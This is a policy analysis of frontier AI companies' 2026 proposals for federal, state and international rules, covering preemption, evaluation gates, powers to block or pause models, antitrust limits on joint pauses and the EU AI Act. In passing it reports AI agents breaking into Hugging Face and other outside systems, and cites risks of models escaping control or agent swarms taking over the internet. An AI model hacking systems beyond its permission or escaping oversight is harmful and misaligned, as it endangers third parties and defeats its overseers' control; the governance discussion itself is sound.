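Trahan's revision of 19 November gave the companies a harder choice. Her new summary describes "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was also adding disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

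A federal floor, which states could exceed, is a good test of whether a company wants a strong national rule or wants to be rid of state rules. A company that mainly wants its rivals bound loses little under a floor, since any stricter duty California adds would apply to those rivals too, while one that mainly wants lighter rules loses most of what it hoped to gain from preemption. However, many Republicans want preemption in exchange for accepting federal rules, and Jung argues that no bill can pass without a bipartisan compromise. Someone who wanted restraint could therefore prefer a ceiling if only a ceiling had enough votes to pass.

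It is unclear whether any frontier developer has accepted a floor. Anthropic has probably come closest. When it announced its first donation to Public First Action in February 2026, it said the group's goals included opposing preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. That would rule out a moratorium on its own, but it would allow a ceiling if the federal law were strong enough. Schruers said in December that the industry's aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake", but he left open whether a floor would qualify.

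The companies' silence on the revision means little so far, because Trahan had released only a summary of it by the end of November. But the FRONTIER Act itself had been public for four months by then, and Anthropic and OpenAI spent record sums on lobbying in Washington during that time. A developer that wants shared restraint has had time to say whether it supports the emergency power and what it would change.

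The bill's chances are modest. If Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will hold both chambers, but they will have only 56 of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Butler didn't expect a president to sign an AI law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

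## The companies' own proposals for binding federal rules

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each described the federal rules they would like. A company can blame the drafting when it objects to someone else's bill, but these proposals were their own. All three called for outside tests of the most capable models, but they disagreed about what should happen when a model fails.

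### Why a power to block matters most

None of the companies asked Congress to order the whole industry to pause. The closest a domestic law could realistically come to shared restraint is a power to block any model that fails a safety test. If the same test applies to every developer, a company that has to hold back its model knows that a rival with an equally dangerous one must do so too. Anthropic said in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would most like third parties to have authority over all relevant frontier developers, which is close to this arrangement.

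If evaluators can test models but not block their release, the collective action problem remains. For example, evaluators might advise two companies to delay their new models by three months. A company that released alone would take $3 billion in sales from the one that waited, and ignoring the advice would cost it $200 million in bad publicity. Each company would do better by releasing, whatever the other did. Both would therefore release and lose $200 million each, though neither would have lost anything if both had waited. A binding order to delay would solve this problem by making both companies wait.

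A power to block models is weaker than a shared pause because it applies to one model at a time, and nobody slows down if every model passes. It may also not cover companies' internal use of their models. Its effect therefore depends on who can use it, on what grounds, and whether it covers training.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its evaluation gate

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) would require testing but let each developer decide whether to release its model. Once CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation office, had enough expertise and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even because of a staff shortage, the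 developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI argued for starting this way because a new institution needs to build up its skills before it takes on more responsibility. A deadline also stops an agency from blocking a model by never finishing its tests. But it would let a developer release a model while evaluators were still investigating an alarming result, and Congress could make the tests meaningless by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most of what the system needs in order to work doesn't exist yet.

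OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". This is hard to reconcile with letting each lab decide when to release. Under the blueprint, CAISI would tell elected officials how fast AI was advancing, including how much AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors. OpenAI didn't propose giving those officials any new power to act on this information.

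The blueprint would make this gap worse by displacing state laws on the same frontier risks once Congress adopted the framework. A state could then no longer ban the release of a dangerous model, and CAISI couldn't block it either.

On liability, OpenAI wrote that the law "should not provide blanket safe harbors". Two months earlier, reporters had found that OpenAI was backing the Illinois bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI could reply that the Illinois protection was conditional, so it wasn't a blanket safe harbor.

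OpenAI went further in September, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning in December. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among the requests. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Such a gate would be an important concession if someone outside the company controlled it.

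But Lehane's post mentions only one such gate, and OpenAI controls it. The company had introduced it for Astra, its newest model, which had to pass before OpenAI used it more widely inside the company. For the national rules, Lehane referred to the June blueprint, which would leave developers, including OpenAI, to make the final decision on releasing their own models.

Lehane asked governments to set shared safety standards for "when and how development should slow or stop", which could cover training as well as release. He didn't say who would enforce them, although Pachocki's essay had recently suggested some candidates. His requests to Congress didn't include a power to stop a model.

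### Anthropic's aviation model

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Amodei proposed a much stronger role for government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were vague, because detailed rules might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. He considered that period over because of Mythos, the Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities. He wanted the government to treat AI models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, and to block or reverse the release of those that don't meet high safety standards. He wrote that AI might need even tougher rules if it came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

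Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. They must also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. The budget test would cover a well-funded lab with no product to sell, which SB 53 exempts from most of its duties.

Developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the full report and the company's most capable models, and would publish its own view of whether the company had judged the risks correctly.

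Anthropic was less definite about blocking unsafe models than Amodei's essay suggests. It recommended penalties for false statements and missing tests, but listed the power to "block or deter" unsafe models under "possible approaches". A power to "deter" could mean only fines, which might not prevent a release. It added that policymakers could begin with a "lighter-touch model" and return to the question later.

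The version with the power to block would let a government agency stop a company from releasing more models until the company corrected a violation. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use. Violations would include skipping an evaluation, giving the evaluator too little time, and releasing a model that the evaluator or the company itself had found to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic suggested several limits on the agency, including one that would prevent it from acting on its own judgment of the danger.

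The comparison with aviation is also inexact. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's approval before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of plane. Anthropic's framework would have evaluators examine companies regularly, but it doesn't clearly require an outside evaluation before each release. A company might therefore release a dangerous model and then face a ban on its next one. None of the listed penalties would stop a training run, even though automated AI research is one of the four dangers.

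Anthropic was much more protective of state law than OpenAI. It asked Congress to leave state laws alone unless lawmakers passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). Even then, Anthropic wanted the federal law to displace only state rules on the specific functions Congress took over, and it said complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

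### The draft bill of October

Anthropic then wrote a bill and showed it privately to members of Congress. Politico published the leaked draft on 16 October. A spokesperson for Anthropic said the draft represented the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework had listed a binding power to stop a model as one of several options. The draft included such a power, but a narrower one.

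The government could block a model's release or use only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Skipping an evaluation could have led to a ban under the June version, but no longer would. Requiring the risk to be imminent also excludes many cases. For example, the government might be unable to block a model that could help terrorists make a pathogen over the next year if no one could show that an attack was close.

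Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop a model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't tell the judge to consider the harm of not stopping the model.

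If an order would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion and prevent a 5% chance of $100 billion in damage, its expected benefit is $5 billion and it is worth making. But if the law mentions only the cost, a judge might give the cost more weight and refuse the order. Judges may consider the danger anyway, but a law meant to prevent catastrophes should require them to.

The draft would have overridden California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. According to Hashim, it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than under existing law. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves, or for what counts as a safe model. Any stronger rule would therefore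 need another act of Congress.

The draft has a reasonable defense. SB 1047, which Calvin worked on, also required the state to persuade a judge, and Anthropic had good reason to want a court to review the administration's decisions. The Trump administration had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. In June an export-control order froze its most powerful models overnight, and it spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hashim also considers the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

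But the fear of political interference explains only some of the limits. It justifies a role for judges and perhaps the ban on action by other agencies, but not telling the judge to weigh only the costs of an order or preventing Commerce from setting standards for evaluators. In 2024 Anthropic had called SB 1047's power to seek an injunction "a vector for overreach". Its own draft suggests that by 2026 it accepted such a power in principle but wanted to confine it to emergencies.

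After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026) also reported the promise in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A good revision would count in the company's favour, though less than if the leak hadn't come first. Changes to the standard for stopping a model would be more telling, but Cimino's remark doesn't cover that standard.

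### Hassabis's standards body

In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a new standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The industry would provide most of its funding, and the board would include independent experts. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored highly enough on them would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from and whether or not anyone could download it.

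Under Hassabis's proposal, companies would at first voluntarily share their models "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that shared its model a week before release would also comply. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. This final stage would create a broad power to block releases, since the government would not have to prove an imminent danger first. But he gave no date for it, saying only that it "could quickly follow", and companies might disagree for years about whether the tests were good enough.

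His proposal is the only one of the three that explicitly mentions slowing the whole industry. If the situation became serious enough, he wrote, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". A slowdown in development would cover training as well as release, and it is almost exactly the condition described in the coordination defense. He didn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary or whether a company could refuse. A body that depends on the labs for its funding might also hesitate to order one.

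At Davos in January, Hassabis said a pause was no use unless the whole world agreed. In his July proposal he called an American body "a strong starting point" for international standards, so he can no longer easily dismiss a rule for being only national. He published the plan on his own blog, so it is better evidence of his views than of what Google's lobbyists will ask for. He didn't discuss state law, which Google had asked Congress to override in 2025.

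The table compares the proposals.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Anthropic's October draft | Hassabis, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models, with no fixed threshold | Developers above 10²⁵ operations with high AI revenue or spending | Developers of the most powerful models | Labs whose models reach set benchmark scores |
| Who tests | CAISI and certified outside assessors | The developer and an independent evaluator | The developer and evaluators registered with Commerce | The standards body, with federal agencies |
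| Power to block a release | None | Yes, as one option | Yes, by court order over an imminent risk | None at first; later a model must pass |
| State law | Displaced on frontier risks | Kept unless the federal law is as strong | Displaced on frontier risks | Not discussed |
| Power to stop training | None | None listed | Covers release and use | Possibly, through a coordinated slowdown |

### Did the companies learn or adapt?

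The companies made these proposals after a series of alarming events, when federal rules were starting to look likely. The timing is consistent with companies having learned from those events, but also with their wanting to influence the rules.

Anthropic can make a good case that it changed its position because of what it learned, not merely to adapt to Congress. In August 2024 Amodei wrote that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, and he asked for them 22 months later, before Congress had gone that far. The House discussion draft of early June relied on safety plans, disclosure and audits. The sponsors added emergency powers to stop a model only when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. Anthropic had suggested a power to block models six weeks earlier, which it would have had little reason to do if it were merely adapting.

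The companies may have been adapting to political changes that were already under way. LawAI, the institute where Bullock works, reports that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had negotiated for months in the House over their draft. OpenAI dated its blueprint two days before Obernolte and Trahan published that draft. In March the White House had told Congress not to create any new federal body to make AI rules, but by June, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, President Trump had shifted towards overseeing the most capable models. A company that saw these changes coming would want to propose its own plan, whatever it thought of the risks.

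The companies' responses to worsening evidence are more informative than when they started proposing rules. The Hugging Face attack in July showed that OpenAI's own safeguards could fail badly. In September OpenAI asked for new duties that would have applied to such an incident, including mandatory monitoring and prompt notice to organisations whose systems a model breaks into. It had apparently learned something about monitoring. But when a company discovers that its own controls don't work, the obvious lesson is that someone else should be able to stop it, and OpenAI still didn't ask for that.

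Anthropic's requests became weaker over the same months, at least on blocking, even though its models had also hacked outside systems. It disclosed a fourth such case on the day of Lehane's post. By October the FRONTIER Act already offered a stronger power than the one in Anthropic's draft. The June freeze is probably the best explanation. The company learned from it how much damage the government could do to it, and that kind of lesson makes a company want protection more than restraint.

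Hassabis published his plan the month after the freeze, which he called "a bit of a wake-up call". But he had already spent months building support for the plan in private, so the idea can't have come from the freeze.

Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) links to its 1 June report, published nine days before Anthropic released its framework, that the company had filed for an offering. OpenAI was preparing one by September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors may welcome uniform national rules and a company that looks responsible, but they are less likely to welcome a law that could keep its main product off the market. A general call for regulation is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity when a company is planning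 an offering, while support for a power to block releases is stronger evidence.

NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House say the companies want rules because they would raise costs for smaller competitors. This is less convincing because all three proposals would exempt developers far from the frontier. The Next Web makes a better objection to OpenAI's list, arguing that a well-funded lab already does everything on it. Such rules would cost OpenAI little even if they harmed nobody else.

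### What the companies did about it

OpenAI backed its September call by endorsing four California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. SB 1119 deals with children's use of chatbots, and AB 1864 with screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't endorsed some of these bills before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. NDTV reports that it had lobbied against some of them. The endorsements were a little embarrassing for the company because they meant changing sides publicly.

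However, OpenAI's announcement came after the legislature had passed all four bills. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times, or the day before, according to The Next Web, so OpenAI could hardly have influenced whether those two became law. None of the four bills, as Lehane describes them, would let the state delay a frontier model.

Both companies have also been generous in describing their past support for state laws. Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, although the company praised the law only after Newsom signed it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic helped to pass the RAISE Act, but any help it gave before the governor signed the act must have been private.

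The companies took a much easier step on 29 September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors, and that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Outsiders can learn very little from it about which companies would accept a binding rule. Meta, for example, signed after months of resisting the idea of a general slowdown.

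Anthropic has spent more money than the other companies on its stated cause. It has donated twice to Public First Action, but only the second donation can count towards Amodei's promise to fund the June proposals. He made that promise four months after the first donation, which Bloomberg Government covered in *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Neither donation shows how hard the company is working for a power to block, because the group campaigns for AI safeguards in general.

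Writing a bill is in some ways a better signal than either donation, because it shows exactly which terms a company wants. Neither OpenAI's blueprint nor Hassabis's essay is a bill. Anthropic did draft one, but circulated it privately, and outsiders could compare it with the June framework only because someone leaked it.

A Senate bill from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune offered a more immediate test. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI as the most supportive of the Senate talks. By late October the three senators had come close to a proposal, but disagreements with Anthropic had put it on hold, according to unnamed sources cited by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, and relayed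 by Newsquawk (2026).

Whether this counts for or against Anthropic depends on what it objected to. If the senators wanted to displace state laws without creating a strong federal rule, Anthropic's resistance was consistent with its June position. If they wanted a broader power to stop models than the one in its draft, Anthropic was obstructing the kind of restraint it says it would accept. OpenAI's support is just as hard to interpret without knowing whether the bill would let anyone block a release. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause. It would be more useful to know what each company told the senators about the power to block releases.

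## Agreements between companies and between countries

An international agreement would most directly test the claim that AI companies would slow down if everyone in the world had to. It would meet the condition that Hassabis set at Davos, and nobody could object that it left foreign rivals unrestrained. But no government has presented the companies with a treaty text that restrains AI development, so no company has had to accept or refuse one. The evidence is mostly statements, which companies can make at little risk while an agreement looks remote.

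Anthropic has made the most specific promise. In June 2026 it published an essay on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors. The company wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading competitors verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the passage and lists Anthropic's conditions. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides.

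### Would a joint pause be illegal?

The labs could agree among themselves to slow down without waiting for governments, but US antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act prohibits companies from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a promise by several labs to stop developing and releasing models looks a lot like such an agreement.

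Safety may not work as a defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue even if the federal government does not.

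The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and tell the other developers, who would then stop work on similar models. The developers would resume work once they had dealt with the danger. The proposal comes in four versions, and Felstead's analysis implies a different legal risk for each.

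| Version | Why a company pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High |
| Shared auditor | A contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower, but still serious |
| Law | A legal duty | Very low |

Firm promises, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pact between companies more effective, but they would also help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

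Antitrust law is a real obstacle, then, but only to private pacts. A company can pause alone or let in outside evaluators without making an agreement with a rival. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court would look very differently at labs that funded safety research together while each set its own timetable than at a private pact. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, antitrust law also generally doesn't punish competitors for jointly asking the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. Antitrust can therefore explain why Altman and Amodei haven't signed a pact, but not why either would hesitate to support a statute.

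### What the companies have asked for

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. OpenAI's 2026 lobbying filings list antitrust protection for competitors that share information. By March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily agreed to share some information, so this is a cautious request. Protection would make this sharing legally safer and perhaps more candid.

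In September 2026, Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", in a footnote that Holland & Knight quotes. The purpose was to let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel", according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worried that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

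The suspicion is reasonable. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators, which requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, from his requests for joint limits, which would also bind its competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) adds that even outside evaluation could become a way to raise rivals' costs if governments required it of every company.

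A company that wanted a cartel would ask the government to bind its rivals, but so would a company that sincerely wanted shared restraint, because it would slow down only if its rivals had to as well. Asking for an antitrust waiver therefore does little to distinguish the two. The waiver's terms would be more informative. A waiver meant for safety could cover limits on training, exclude any discussion of prices or customers, give outsiders a record of the meetings, and expire after a year or two. A company that wanted a cartel would resist most of those terms.

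### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted to have the option later.

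Amodei signed, as did several other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's staff gave 533 of the signatures (47%), OpenAI's 330, Google's 191 and Meta's 62.

Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. According to Axios, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to the White House about the need to pace AI. The signatures from Google and Meta employees are evidence only of those employees' views.

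A company that never intends to slow down can easily endorse research into tools for a slowdown. But if that research gives governments reliable ways to check what a lab is training, companies will lose one of their best reasons for not stopping, because Anthropic's June promise and any agreement with China both depend on verification. A developer could show that it welcomes such checks by letting researchers test the methods in its own data centres.

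### Amodei's plan and the replies

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, asked all labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. Amodei, who had never favored a pause, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that one made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if the labs spent it on safety.

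He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

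Amodei said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also preferred a law to a voluntary agreement between companies. A passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method, because it would cover those that refuse to cooperate. He suggested four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The first is a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause.

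The other chief executives replied quickly to Amodei's call to slow frontier development. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", with details still to settle, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. Only Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, citing Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security.

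These replies commit the companies to much less than the headlines suggested. Altman promised only the first step, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A lab that did this could still use its unreleased model to build the next one, the process that worries Amodei most.

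Even arranging for evaluators has proved difficult. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property. The American Conservative, which is hostile to the plan, reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. The payment would be a large sunk cost for Anthropic, but it would also give Accenture a strong reason to keep its client happy.

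Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* why coordination is so hard when four of the people caught up in the race say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. Antitrust law and mistrust are part of the answer. But the leaders of four large American developers then all praised the idea of pacing within about two days of each other, and none of them published a draft of the limits they would accept.

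### Does Anthropic want a pause that binds everyone?

Amodei gave some of the details at the end of November, when he proposed a US law that would let the government block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable, according to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He also wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and wrote that a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". These proposals go well beyond Anthropic's October draft bill, which put a ceiling on state laws and covered only imminent risks. Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have been responding to criticism of the leaked draft. The next version of the bill should show whether Anthropic will ask legislators for what Amodei has asked for in public.

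Anthropic also showed restraint when no other company had to do the same. It delayed the pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

In the same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", which is awkward for the coordination defense. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A pause that bound everyone would remove the first reason, but the other two would remain. If those are enough to make a pause undesirable, Anthropic wouldn't want one even if every rival stopped.

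This could be consistent with Anthropic's June promise, since a temporary pause is different from an indefinite one. Amodei clearly supports slowing down, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Until Amodei answers, the fairest reading is that Anthropic accepts shared pacing, and perhaps a short shared pause, but hasn't said that it would accept a long one.

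### Agencies, summits and hotlines

OpenAI described an international regime before its rivals did. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies used their models. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grew each year. Amodei's plan three years later was similar, so the idea is not new to OpenAI. But no government had drafted a treaty to create the agency, so OpenAI risked little by proposing it.

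At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. These promises didn't depend on what competitors did, which is in tension with the coordination defense. The commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds, so a company could avoid breaking its promise by setting them high. Still, Anthropic's 2026 statement that it couldn't follow some safety measures alone is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments.

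Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The council can impose duties on every member state, although the United States and China can each veto them. A company that wanted worldwide restraint could ask the UN for specific measures. The Toda Peace Institute, for example, argues that Amodei's coalition of democracies is too narrow, and wants the General Assembly to start work on verification and to give an international body the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. If a frontier developer backed such a proposal, that would be better evidence of its willingness to slow down with everyone else than another warning.

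The United States and China took a smaller step two days after the briefing. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology. Amodei applauded both. A reporting channel doesn't slow AI development, but it can come before agreements that do. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

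### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union has the only binding rules for frontier AI that cover many countries. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this category.

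The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The act is therefore a restraining rule for models sold in Europe, but it gives the EU no clear power to stop a training run in California.

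OpenAI lobbied to limit the act while legislators were still writing it. In a 2022 white paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published in June 2023, it argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. That was defensible, since GPT-3 was fairly weak, but Altman's comments in London in May 2023 were less so. Two days after proposing the international agency, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's rules but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days. The episode suggests that he found a distant global regulator easier to accept than EU rules that were already in draft. Late in 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, a position that suited European developers such as Mistral in Paris.

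The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| Company | Position on the code in summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed |
| Google | Signed, while warning that the act and the code could slow AI in Europe |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
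| Meta | Refused to sign |

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Meta's refusal to sign fits its general position and breaks no promise. xAI objected to other parts of the code, particularly on copyright, but accepted the safety chapter, which is the most relevant here. Developers that sign that chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

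Because the developer makes that judgment itself, an evading company could sign too. The act also binds companies that don't sign, and they must show compliance some other way, so signing may just be the easiest way to obey a law that already exists. OpenAI also used its signature a month later, when it asked California to accept the European code in place of state rules. The signatures are weak evidence that companies want restraint. A company's response the first time the Commission asks it to withdraw a model will be much stronger evidence.

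### Calling for agreement while racing China

Critics say that the companies ask for global cooperation while telling their own governments to beat China. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that people acting for the industry have cited an arms race with China to oppose regulation since the mid-2010s, including a federal data protection law. OpenAI's record supports the charge. It raised competition with China in its letters on SB 1047 and SB 53, although neither bill would have slowed American labs much.

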